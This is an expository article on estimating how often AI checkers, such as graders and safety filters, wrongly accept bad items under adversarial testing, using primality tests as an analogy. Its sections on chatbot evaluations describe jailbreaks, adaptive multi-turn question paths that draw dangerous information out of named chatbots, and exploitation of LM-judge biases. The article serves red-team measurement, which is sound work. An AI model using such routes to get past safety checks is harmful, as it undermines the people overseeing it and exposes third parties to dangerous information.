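# Estimating the soundness of an AI checker from limited adversarial testing

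## What it means for a checker to be sound

A checker is a procedure that accepts or rejects each item submitted to it. Many checkers now rely partly or entirely on an AI model. The model may check whether a mathematical proof is valid, grade answers from students or from another model in training, or block chatbot requests for help with something like making a weapon. Acceptance means something different in each case, but any checker can err by rejecting an item it should accept or accepting one it should reject.

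Wrongful acceptance matters most when somebody is trying to cause it. A student may pad a proof to hide a gap, and a user may reword a forbidden request until the filter lets it through. An attacker is any person, model or algorithm that searches for bad items the checker will accept, and a checker is sound to the extent that it keeps rejecting bad items despite the search. Nobody can test every possible attacker, so people estimate soundness from a limited number of attempts to defeat the checker. The conclusions such an estimate can support depend on definitions that are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

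### Completeness and soundness

Soundness and completeness come from the theory of interactive proofs, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff set out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (1989). An interactive proof is a conversation between two machines, a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. The verifier has limited time, can toss coins, and must accept or reject. Completeness requires that the verifier accept a true statement with probability close to 1 when the prover is honest. Soundness requires that it accept a false statement with probability close to 0, whatever machine takes the prover's place. In both conditions, the permitted error shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of the statement's length. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover or know how it works;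 as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it need only trust the randomness of its own coin tosses.

Completeness needs only one prover who can make the case for a true statement, while soundness is a claim about all provers, including ones that nobody has thought of. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) kept this asymmetry in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, where they applied the definitions to neural networks that learn to verify. They required that some prover be able to help the verifier recognise every true case, and that no prover be able to trick it into accepting a false one.

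Soundness requires a bound on false acceptance that holds for every prover strategy, and a good average score does not provide one. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) separates guarantees of this kind from those that bound average error over a distribution of tasks. Its example is language models used as judges, which agree well with human preferences overall but favour answers because of their position, their length or because the judge itself wrote them. These biases may cause few errors on ordinary answers, but a prover who knows of them can exploit them every time.

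### A checker for prime numbers

The Miller-Rabin test contains no AI, but mathematicians understand it well enough to illustrate all of these distinctions with exact numbers. The submitted item is an odd number n, which the test either accepts as "probably prime" or rejects as composite (a product of smaller factors). Cryptographic software uses the test heavily because many encryption schemes depend on large primes, and methods that prove primality tend to be slow.

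In one round, the test picks a base a between 1 and n − 1 and writes n − 1 as 2ᵉ × d with d odd. It then computes the remainder of aᵈ after division by n. If the remainder is 1 or n − 1, n passes. Otherwise, the test squares the remainder up to e − 1 times, reducing the result modulo n each time, and n passes if any result is n − 1. A prime passes with every base, so completeness is perfect. A composite fails with most bases, but never with all of them.

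The number 2047, which is 23 × 89, is the first composite listed in *Strengthening the Baillie-PSW primality test* (2020) as passing with base 2. It passes because n − 1 is 2 × 1023, and 2¹⁰²³ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2047. This follows because 2¹¹ is 2048, which leaves remainder 1, and 1023 is a multiple of 11. With base 3, 2047 fails. *Prime and Prejudice* (Albrecht, Massimo and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a formula for counting the bases that let a composite through, which for 2047 gives 242 out of 2,046, or about 12%. The test will therefore accept 2047 every time if it always uses base 2, but only about one time in eight if it draws its base at random.

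Rabin proved that no composite passes with more than a quarter of the possible bases. So if the test runs t rounds and draws a fresh random base for each, any composite passes all of them with probability at most 4⁻ᵗ. "Fresh" means that the attacker must choose the number to be tested before the bases are drawn and cannot predict them.

### Three different rates

A false acceptance rate is the probability that the checker accepts an item that it should reject. The figure means nothing until one states where the bad items come from, and three sources give three quantities:

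- f(D) is the false acceptance rate on ordinary errors: the probability that the checker accepts a bad item drawn at random from some source D, such as the mistakes that students usually make.
- s(A,b) is the rate that one attacker A achieves with budget b: the probability that A, after spending b on the search, submits a bad item and the checker accepts it. The budget covers attempts, time, money, computation and access.
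- ε(b) is the soundness error: the maximum of s(A,b) over all allowed attackers A. Which attackers are allowed, and what they know and want, is the business of the threat model.

For the Miller-Rabin test, f(D) is very small. *Average case error estimates for the strong probable prime test* (Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance, 1993) analyses a procedure that draws random odd numbers of a given length, puts each through t rounds of the test, and returns the first to pass them all. The paper bounds the probability that the returned number is composite. For 2,048-bit numbers and three rounds, the bound is below 2⁻¹³⁴. This figure bounds the share of accepted numbers that are composite. The share of composites that the test accepts is even smaller, because composites outnumber primes by roughly 700 to one among random odd numbers of that length.

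If the bases are fixed and known, an attacker can build a composite that passes the test for all of them instead of drawing one at random. Arnault (1995), in *Rabin-Miller primality test*, did this for the bases in the algebra program ScratchPad, which reported his composites as "probably prime". In the general form of his method, the attacker looks for a composite that is a product of a few primes. Each base restricts the remainders that those primes may leave. The Chinese remainder theorem merges these conditions into one, and the attacker tries candidates that satisfy it until every factor is prime. A longer list of bases adds conditions and makes the composite larger, but changes little else. More recently, Alcantarilla Sánchez, Cottaar and colleagues (2026), in *Ours Goes to 211*, built a composite that passes the related Solovay-Strassen test for every base up to 211.

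Albrecht and colleagues applied these methods to the primality tests in more than a dozen cryptographic libraries in real use, tailoring a composite number to each. Five of their results appear below, where t is the number of rounds the user requests.

| Library | How the test chose its bases | Documented failure rate | Highest rate that Albrecht and colleagues achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL 1.1.1-pre6 | At random, with 2 rounds by default for numbers of 1,300 bits or more | Below 2⁻⁸⁰ | 1/16 |
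| GNU GMP 6.1.2 | From a random number generator with a constant starting state | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% for t up to 15 |
| Mini-GMP 6.1.2 | From a fixed formula | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% for t up to 101 |
| JSBN 1.4 | At random from the primes below 1,000 | Below 2⁻ᵗ | 100% |
| LibTomMath 1.0.1 | In order, from a fixed list of 256 primes | 4⁻ᵗ | 100% |

OpenSSL's case is a confusion of f(D) with ε(b). Its developers took the number of rounds from the estimates for random numbers, which is correct when the library is generating a prime for its own use. The same default also governed the checking of numbers that arrived from outside, where an attacker could send a composite of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1), with x odd and both factors prime. Numbers of this form pass each round with probability close to a quarter, the most that Rabin's theorem allows, so two rounds let them through one time in sixteen. (The practical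 damage was limited, since OpenSSL imposed a further condition on the numbers it used for key exchange, and Albrecht and colleagues could not meet it with a composite that was of any use to an attacker.)

JSBN chose its bases at random, but from a list of only 168 primes. A single 4,279-bit composite passes with every one of them, so no number of rounds will catch it. GMP's bases looked random but depended only on n, so an attacker could work them out in advance.

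When the bases are fresh and random, the soundness error for large numbers is known almost exactly. Rabin's theorem bounds it at 4⁻ᵗ for t rounds, and composites of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) come very close to that bound. With three rounds, the error is about 1/64. The average for random numbers, using the same test and number of rounds, is 2⁻¹³⁴, which shows how far an average can be from the worst case.

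### Why testing gives only a lower bound

Suppose that a tester tries one attacker, A₀, and A₀ is among those that the threat model allows. Since ε(b) is the maximum over all of them,

s(A₀,b) ≤ ε(b).

The inequality gives only a lower bound on the soundness error. If A₀ succeeds 5% of the time, the soundness error is at least 5% and may be 100%. Taking the best of ten attackers can raise the lower bound, but it gives no upper bound. The lower bound also carries sampling error, because a tester observes a frequency in a finite number of trials, not s(A₀,b) itself. If the tester had access that real attackers will lack, A₀ is not an allowed attacker and the inequality does not apply. It can be hard to determine what access real attackers will have. Sedlacek, Jancar and Svenda (2020), in *Fooling primality tests on smartcards*, found that they often could not call a smartcard's primality test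 directly and had to trigger it by planting composites among the card's cryptographic parameters.

GMP shows that a checker's worst-case false acceptance rate can be far above the lower bound established by testing. The obvious attack is to generate composites of the form (2x + 1)(4x + 1) until one passes all 15 rounds. For 1,024-bit numbers, Albrecht and colleagues estimated that this would take roughly 2⁴⁷ trials, each with at least one primality test on a 512-bit number, which they judged prohibitive. A tester who knew only this attack would have reported a null result, meaning a search that ended without a false acceptance. Albrecht and colleagues instead restricted x to a special form, so that far more of the candidates had a chance, and found a composite that the same checker accepts every time. The search took 33,885 core-hours, a little under four years on a single core.

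A checker can also withstand decades of attempts to fool it without being proven sound. The Baillie-PSW primality test combines one Miller-Rabin round in base 2 with a Lucas test, and when Albrecht and colleagues wrote in 2018, nobody had found a composite that passes both. They could not fool the libraries that used such a combination, including Java's, and they recommended it to the others. An exhaustive computation had ruled out exceptions below 2⁶⁴, but Carl Pomerance had given a heuristic argument in 1984 that infinitely many exist. The recommendation is reasonable, given how long capable people have searched, but it rests on a conjecture about numbers of cryptographic size. The 0% they record for these libraries means that they had no attack.

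An upper bound on ε(b) requires a premise about the untested attackers. A theorem can supply it, as Rabin's does for every composite. Rabin's theorem requires the bases to be random and unpredictable, and GMP's documentation still gave the bound of 4⁻ᵗ after the software stopped meeting that condition. Exhaustive search can also supply the premise. Sorenson and Webster (2015), in *Strong Pseudoprimes to Twelve Prime Bases*, found the smallest composite that passes with each of the first 13 primes as base, about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A test that uses those 13 fixed bases makes no mistakes on smaller numbers, so its soundness error over that range is exactly zero. If the attacker can also submit that composite, the soundness error is 1.

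Most AI checkers can't be proven sound or tested on every input. For a language model that grades essays, no theorem covers all essays, and there are far too many to enumerate. An argument that the checker is sound must therefore rest on an empirical premise, either that the attackers in the test were nearly as good as the best the threat model allows, or that the search left little of the space unexamined. Either premise may be true, but the success rate measured in the test is not evidence for it.

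### One attempt, many attempts, any at all

The claim that a checker "can be fooled 6% of the time" can mean several things. One possible meaning is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is 1/16, or about 6%, for the composites built against OpenSSL's default.

A defender usually needs to know the chance that something gets through after k attempts, which depends on the checker as well as the attacker. Albrecht and colleagues note that if an application silently rejects bad numbers, a malicious server can keep sending them until one passes. OpenSSL draws new bases each time, so the attempts are independent and the chance of at least one success is 1 − (15/16)ᵏ, which exceeds 95% by the 47th attempt. A checker with fixed bases always gives the same verdict on the same number, so after a rejection the attacker has to find a different number.

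Whether the checker accepts any bad item at all is a separate question, and how much the answer matters depends on how the bases are chosen. If they are random, every odd composite n has some chance of passing, because the bases 1 and n − 1 always let it through, so only the size of that chance is of interest. If the bases are fixed, the checker is deterministic and accepts a given composite either always or never. One accepted composite is then enough to ruin it, since anyone who learns the number succeeds at the first attempt. Taken literally, the maximum over all attackers includes one who happens to know the number already, so the soundness error of any deterministic checker is either 0 or 1. An intermediate figure makes sense only if the threat model limits what attackers know at the start and what they can find out. The definition therefore needs the budget b, and a soundness figure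 given without one is hard to interpret.

Evidence about AI checkers comes from random samples of bad items, from statistical methods for failures too rare to sample, from models trained to fool the checker, and from human attackers in timed searches and public contests. When a search finds no failures, measures of how thorough it was help in judging how strong that evidence is. Some tasks also have randomised checks with proved bounds that, like Rabin's, hold against every attacker.

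## Testing on a random sample of bad items

The simplest way to estimate f(D), the false acceptance rate on items from a stated source D, is to draw n bad items at random from that source, submit them to the checker and count how many it accepts. If the draws are independent and the checker stays the same throughout, the count k has a binomial distribution and k/n estimates f(D). The estimate can be too low by chance, so testers should also report an upper confidence bound.

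### The bound after a clean test

*The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (Clopper and Pearson, 1934) gives the usual bound. For k acceptances, the 95% upper bound is the false acceptance rate at which k or fewer acceptances would occur 5% of the time. At any higher rate, a count that low would be even less likely.

The calculation is easiest when k = 0. A checker with false acceptance rate p rejects all n items with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the bound

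U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − U) = ln(0.05)/n ≈ −2.996/n. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, so U is close to 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit on the risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

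Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the bound for test sets of the sizes AI developers use. If a model gives no harmful output on 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a well-known collection of harmful requests), the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With 2,100 prompts it is 0.14%. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* that getting below 0.1% takes 2,995 clean results. One acceptance among 520 items would raise the bound from 0.57% to about 0.9%.

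The 95% means that a tester who always computes bounds this way will be right at least 95% of the time over repeated samples. It isn't the probability that this checker's rate lies below the bound. That probability requires a prior, a view of the likely rates before the test, and the choice of prior matters a great deal after a clean test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%. Priors that statisticians commonly use to express ignorance give anything from almost zero to 1.8%, and a prior based on the known risk of the old agent gives 0.11%. The Clopper-Pearson bound needs no prior but tends to be wide. According to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013), some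 regulators insist on exact intervals of this kind because their coverage never falls below the stated level.

The guarantee holds only if the tester fixes n before seeing any results. Mandap and colleagues point out that stopping when the count looks good requires a different calculation. The test items must also have played no part in building the checker. Even when these conditions are met, a clean result can be quite likely when the true rate is higher than one would want. Kaur calculates that a checker that wrongly accepts one bad item in a thousand has a 59% chance of getting through 520 bad items without a mistake.

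### Items that resemble one another

Independence is often the first condition to fail. Suppose a tester assembles 500 bad items by writing 20 templates and rewording each 25 times. A checker that catches one version of a template will probably catch most of the other versions, so the 500 verdicts provide less information than 500 independent verdicts would.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the observed rate. It equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation. The correlation runs from 0, when verdicts within a cluster are no more alike than verdicts on unrelated items, to 1, when they are identical. With m = 25 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 500 items give about as much information as 500 / 3.4 ≈ 147 independent ones.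 Putting 147 into the formula for a clean test raises the bound from 0.6% to 2.0%.

Kaur advises against that last step. The Clopper-Pearson formula requires a whole number of independent trials, and the design effect is a statement about variance. The bound after a clean test depends on something else, the probability of no acceptances at all. A beta-binomial model gives that probability directly. In this model each template has its own false acceptance rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p, and the verdicts on its variants are independent once that rate is fixed. The probability that all m variants of a template are rejected is the product, for j from 0 to m − 1, of

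(b + j)/(a + b + j), where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ.

Raising this to the 20th power, for 20 templates, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives a bound of 1.2%. The shortcut overstated how much sharing templates loosens the bound. At low rates in this model, a template that produces any false acceptances produces about two on average. The second false acceptance adds to the variance but doesn't affect whether the test is clean, so the 500 items count as about 250 independent ones for this purpose.

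A clean test gives no information about ρ, because every verdict is the same. The value has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from an earlier version of the checker that made mistakes. A tester who doesn't want to assume a value for ρ can count each template as a single trial. Twenty clean trials then give a bound of 13.9%, which holds however strongly the variants of a template are related, provided the templates are independent draws.

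The choice of unit can also obscure a published result. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a chatbot released in 2023. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. The 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. The rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is therefore unknown.

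### Which items belong in the denominator

A false acceptance rate divides by the number of bad items. An October 2026 audit shows how easy it is to use another denominator by mistake. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find counterexamples to false conjectures, each made by removing one hypothesis from an undergraduate theorem. Each conjecture has its own checker, a short Python program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which tests whether a proposed counterexample satisfies the remaining hypotheses and violates the conclusion. For the audit, one of the researchers judged 177 of the trained model's answers independently of the checkers.

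| | Judged valid | Judged invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 99 | 2 | 101 |
| Rejected by the checker | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 101 | 76 | 177 |

Zouak and colleagues report a "false-accept rate" of 2.0% (2/101), which is the share of acceptances that were mistaken. The estimate of f(D) is instead the share of invalid answers that the checkers accepted, which is 2/76, or 2.6%. The checkers also rejected 76 answers in total, but this is a coincidence.

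Even this figure is right only if accepted and rejected answers entered the audit in the proportions in which they normally occur. They may not have done. Accepted answers make up 57% of the audit, but on the full test set the checkers accepted only about 45% of answers from the same mix of trained models. The correction is simple. If the checkers accept a share a of all answers, then

f(D) = a(2/101) / [a(2/101) + (1 − a)(74/76)].

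The false acceptance rate is 1.6% with a = 0.45, but the same audit results would imply 7.5% with a = 0.8. Sampling error matters more than the correction here, because two mistakes in 101 acceptances are compatible with a true share of mistakes of about 6%, which would put f(D) near 5%.

The two rates can be much further apart than this. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the share of acceptances that are correct as πv/(πv + (1 − π)f), where π is the share of submitted items that are good, v is the completeness and f is the false acceptance rate. When good items are rare, most acceptances can be mistaken even if f is tiny. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject because the newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for certain metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three bounds the test's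 false positive rate at 0.023%. But the disorder affects about one baby in 250,000, so if the false positive rate were that high, a positive result would be right less than 2% of the time. Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of the false positive rate was one in 14,000, from which they put the chance that she had the disorder at about 5%.

Someone who relies on accepted answers needs to know what share of them is wrong. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound directly to that share, for verifiers that score a model's chains of reasoning and accept the highest-scoring ones. But the share changes with the mix of submissions even if the checker stays the same, and an attacker can change the mix at will. Estimates of soundness therefore condition on the item being bad.

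### Errors in the reference labels

All of these calculations assume the reference labels are correct. In the audit by Zouak and colleagues, a single annotator assigned the labels, so the rate at which a second annotator would have disagreed is unknown.

If some of the "bad" items are really good, a checker that rightly accepts them appears to be making mistakes. If 1% of the items are mislabelled, a perfect checker will appear to have a false acceptance rate of about 1%. Mislabelled items are hard to keep out, even when testers construct the items to be bad. For example, removing a hypothesis from a theorem doesn't always make it false. Zouak and colleagues filtered 18,262 candidate conjectures down to 4,707, but the audit still found one that was true. The trained model had correctly replied that there was no counterexample, and the checker rejected the reply. The annotator counted this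 as a wrong rejection, although the checker's job is to accept only valid counterexamples and the reply didn't contain one.

The opposite error is more dangerous because it hides false acceptances. It arises when somebody has to judge after the test whether an accepted item was bad. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a study reports zero events. If reviewers recognise only half of the false acceptances and find none in a test on 520 items, the test bounds half the true rate at 0.57%, so the bound on the true rate is 1.15%. This adjustment requires knowing what share of false acceptances the reviewers miss, which is difficult if the arguments that fool the checker also fool them. Many tests now use a language model as the reviewer, which has its own error rates.

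### Defining the distribution formally

Test sets are often just whatever prompts somebody collected, which makes it unclear what population the bound describes. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by defining the sampling distribution first. Its framework, C3LLM, estimates the share of five-question conversations in which a chatbot reveals dangerous information. The chatbot acts as its own checker here, and each such conversation counts as a false acceptance.

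They began with 68 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, of which 28 concerned chemical and biological weapons and 40 concerned cybercrime. For each request, language models wrote milder questions about people or books connected with the subject (Alfred Nobel, for instance, where the request was for a bomb), and Wang and colleagues kept 100 of them. They linked two questions if a numerical measure of similarity put them between 0.4 and 0.8, so that linked questions were related but not near-duplicates. They then defined four ways of drawing a conversation:

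- five questions at random, each with a 20% chance of being preceded by a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round a model's safety training;
- a path of linked questions;
- a path of linked questions that ends close to the harmful request;
- an adaptive path, which tends to move towards the harmful request after the chatbot answers and away from it after a refusal.

For each request and method, they drew 50 independent conversations, had GPT-4o judge whether any reply revealed the target information, and computed a two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval. The table gives the median lower and upper limits over the 40 cybercrime requests. The chatbots date from 2024 and 2025.

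| Chatbot | Random, some jailbreaks | Linked path | Path ending near the request | Adaptive path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 40.3–69.1% | 53.3–80.5% | 56.5–83.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 26.4–54.8% | 43.2–71.8% | 39.3–68.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
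| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.1–10.6% | 0.0–7.1% |

Samples of 50 conversations can show that a chatbot is unsafe, but not that it is safe to any demanding standard, because the interval reaches 7.1% even when none of the conversations are harmful. (The one-sided bound would be 5.8%, because it allows a 5% chance of error at the upper end instead of 2.5%.) Any mistakes GPT-4o made as a judge would also affect the intervals.

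Fixed scripts could miss much of this. Wang and colleagues put the same questions to the chatbots in their original fixed sets of five. For Mistral Large, the observed rate was more than five percentage points below the certified lower limit in 38 of the 160 combinations of cybercrime request and sampling method. This happened in only two combinations for gpt-oss-120b and in none for Nova Premier.

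The results for Claude Sonnet 4 depend heavily on how the conversations were drawn. The median interval is 2.8% to 20.5% with random questions and occasional jailbreaks, and 19.5% to 46.7% with the adaptive path. For DeepSeek-R1, the random questions give the higher interval. Each interval is valid for its own distribution, but a real attacker might not use any of the four distributions.

### Why the bound does not extend to attackers

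Let Q be the distribution that the test items come from and P the distribution of items that an attacker submits. A test on items from Q places no upper bound on the checker's false acceptance rate under P, however many items the checker rejects. Kaur proves this with a short example. Suppose the checker accepts every bad item in some set A and rejects all others, Q produces a member of A once in a million draws, and the attacker does so 99% of the time. A test on 2,100 items from Q will find no false acceptances with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)²¹⁰⁰, or 99.8%. The tester will then report an upper bound of 0.14%, which is correct under Q, but the attacker will succeed 99% of the time. A larger test doesn't help, because A could be even rarer under Q and the attacker's success rate just as high.

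The JSBN primality test almost never accepts a large random composite, but it always accepts the composite that Albrecht and colleagues built.

Using a bound under Q to bound the false acceptance rate under P requires an assumption about how far apart Q and P are. Mandap and colleagues state one such assumption in terms of total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of items. For a fixed checker, the false acceptance rate under P is at most the rate under Q plus this distance. If the distance were known to be at most 0.05, a bound of 0.14% under Q would become 5.14% under P. In Kaur's example the distance is at least 0.98, so the bound is close to 100% and useless.

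In practice nobody knows the distance from a test set to real attacks. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 messages that ordinary users had sent to chatbots. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to one another and about 0.06 to the users' messages. The benchmark prompts are clearly unlike ordinary use, but they could be close to what attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Even such a collection would describe only past attacks. Mandap and colleagues note that choosing a document after querying the detector changes the distribution it comes from, and an attacker who can query a checker will keep choosing until they find something in A.

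## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Random sampling takes a very large number of draws when a checker accepts only one bad item in a million. By the rule of three, showing that the false acceptance rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes about three million rejections in a row, and estimating the rate takes many more draws. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that measuring a rate of 10⁻⁹ to within 10% would take about 10¹¹ draws. Rates this low still matter at scale, since a checker with a rate of 10⁻⁶ will accept about a thousand of every billion bad items.

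An attacker can help measure such a rate as well as find individual failures. A good search produces false acceptances far more often than the source D does. If the tester knows how much more likely the search is to produce each item than D is, they can correct for the difference and estimate the rate under D.

### Importance sampling

Let d(x) be the probability that D produces the bad item x, and let a(x) be 1 if the checker accepts x and 0 if it doesn't. The false acceptance rate is then

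f(D) = Σ d(x) a(x),

where the sum runs over all bad items. Now take a second source, G, which uses the results of a search to favour items that the checker is likely to accept, and which produces x with probability g(x). Multiplying and dividing each term by g(x) gives

f(D) = Σ g(x) × [d(x)/g(x)] × a(x).

The right-hand side is an average over draws from G, in which each accepted item counts as its weight, d(x)/g(x), and each rejected item counts as zero. To estimate this average, the tester draws n items from G, adds up the weights of those the checker accepts, and divides by n. This method is importance sampling. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests, provided G can produce every false acceptance that D can.

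Suppose that 1,000 draws from G yield 100 false acceptances, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵. The estimated rate is

(100 × 10⁻⁵) / 1,000 = 10⁻⁶.

The precision depends on two things, which Yang and colleagues separate in a formula for the variance of the estimate, here divided by the square of the true rate:

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of draws from G that are false acceptances, and χ² measures how unevenly G amplifies different failures. In the example, r is 0.1. If every possible failure has the same weight, χ² is zero, so the standard error is √(9/1,000) times the rate, or about 9.5% of it. Random sampling from D would need about 110 million draws to reach the same standard error.

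### When the search misses a region

Now suppose the checker also accepts a second kind of bad item, which D produces with probability 10⁻⁴ and which the search never finds. The true rate is then 1.01 × 10⁻⁴, so the estimate of 10⁻⁶ is about 100 times too low. The tester can't detect this from the sample, in which all 100 weights are equal, and will report a standard error of 9.5%.

The guarantee of unbiasedness is little help. If G cannot produce the second kind of item, the guarantee doesn't apply. If G produces it with probability 10⁻⁸, the guarantee applies, but only about one test in 100,000 will include such an item. In that test, the item's weight will be 10⁻⁴/10⁻⁸, or 10,000, and the estimate will be about 10, which is impossible for a probability. Nearly all the other tests will give an estimate near 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times too low, even though the average over all the tests is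 correct.

Testers often check the effective sample size, which falls when a few draws carry most of the weight. In the example it is as high as it can be, because the observed failures have equal weights. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when G covers unseen failures poorly. They also point out that training a model to serve as G can make the problem worse. Each update raises the probability of the failures that the search already favours and may lower the probability of the others, making them harder to discover.

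One precaution is to take some of the draws from D itself, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. If half the draws come from D, no weight can exceed 2, so a single item cannot produce an absurd estimate. But 500 draws from D would have only a 5% chance of including the second kind of failure, while a separate random sample of 30,000 items would have a 95% chance. Such a sample is a useful check on the search, but it would probably miss a region of probability 10⁻⁵, and missing that region would be enough to make the estimate 11 times too low.

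### Adaptive multilevel splitting

A second method reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. It requires a score that shows how close the checker came to accepting an item, such as the mark out of 100 that a grader gives before comparing it with a pass mark. To estimate a rate of about 10⁻⁶, the tester could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 bad items from D and score them.
2. Find the score that the top 100 items reach. This is the first level, and an item from D has a probability of about 0.1 of reaching it.
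3. Discard the other 900 items and replace them with copies of the 100 survivors.
4. Make small random changes to the copies, undoing any change that takes an item below the level. The rule for keeping changes must also respect D, so that the new population resembles a sample of the items from D that reach the level.
5. Find the score that the top 100 of the new population reach, make it the next level, and repeat until the level is the pass mark.

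If this takes six steps, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or 10⁻⁶. The last step's fraction is rarely exactly 0.1. If 230 of the 1,000 items pass after five full steps, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.23, or 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The method is called "adaptive" because the scores determine the levels.

The first step takes 1,000 verdicts and each of the other five takes 900 new ones, for a total of 5,500. If the items at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the rate, and random sampling would need about 19 million draws to match it. The real error is larger because copies of the same survivor resemble one another.

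Splitting can also miss a region of failures. Some flawed proofs may fool a grader only because they contain one exact phrase, and score badly if any word of it is missing. The early steps will then discard the items closest to this failure and keep those that lead towards others. A checker that returns only "accept" or "reject" provides no score, so the tester has to find a substitute. For text that a model is still writing, the ideal score would be the probability that it will end in a failure, but Yang and colleagues note that computing this is as hard as the original problem.

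*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to unfinished answers. The tester pauses the model at intervals and groups its partial answers by how likely each seems to end in the rare event. The tester then copies answers in the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. The estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it less precise.

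### Low-probability estimation in language models

Wu and Hilton (2024) began the study of such methods in language models with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They called the problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a given model's output has a yes-or-no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to sample.

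Wu and Hilton chose a very simple property, that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is a particular target. The models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. They drew each input's tokens independently from one of eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs through each model for each distribution. They picked 256 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method had a budget of 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls, so random sampling would usually not have produced the target even once.

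The researchers compared importance sampling with a new approach, activation extrapolation. One importance sampling method adjusted the probabilities of each input token separately, using gradients to see which tokens pushed the model towards the target. The other took a random walk through complete inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that worked together. They adapted this walk from an algorithm for jailbreaking chatbots, and noted that any attack method can become an estimator if the tester can compute the importance weights.

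Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on random inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies where the target output would rank highest. It doesn't search for inputs that trigger the target. The better version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each activation into two parts and treats the parts as independent, so it can pair every first part with every second part and turn n samples into n² artificial ones.

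Both importance sampling methods beat QLD. QLD beat a simpler extrapolation from a bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same answer for every target. Of the two importance sampling methods, adjusting tokens separately worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because importance sampling fails when triggering inputs are too hard to find. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, so importance sampling would estimate that string's probability as zero. But the probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

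### Zero estimates and the cost of being too low

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, returned to the same models and inputs, again with targets between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. For the rarest targets, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. This is a dangerous mistake for a safety test, and it also makes the methods hard to compare. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate p̂ of a true probability p by the loss

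p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is infinite when p̂ is zero. They avoided this by fitting a curve to each method's estimates before scoring them, but fitting the curve requires the true probabilities, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

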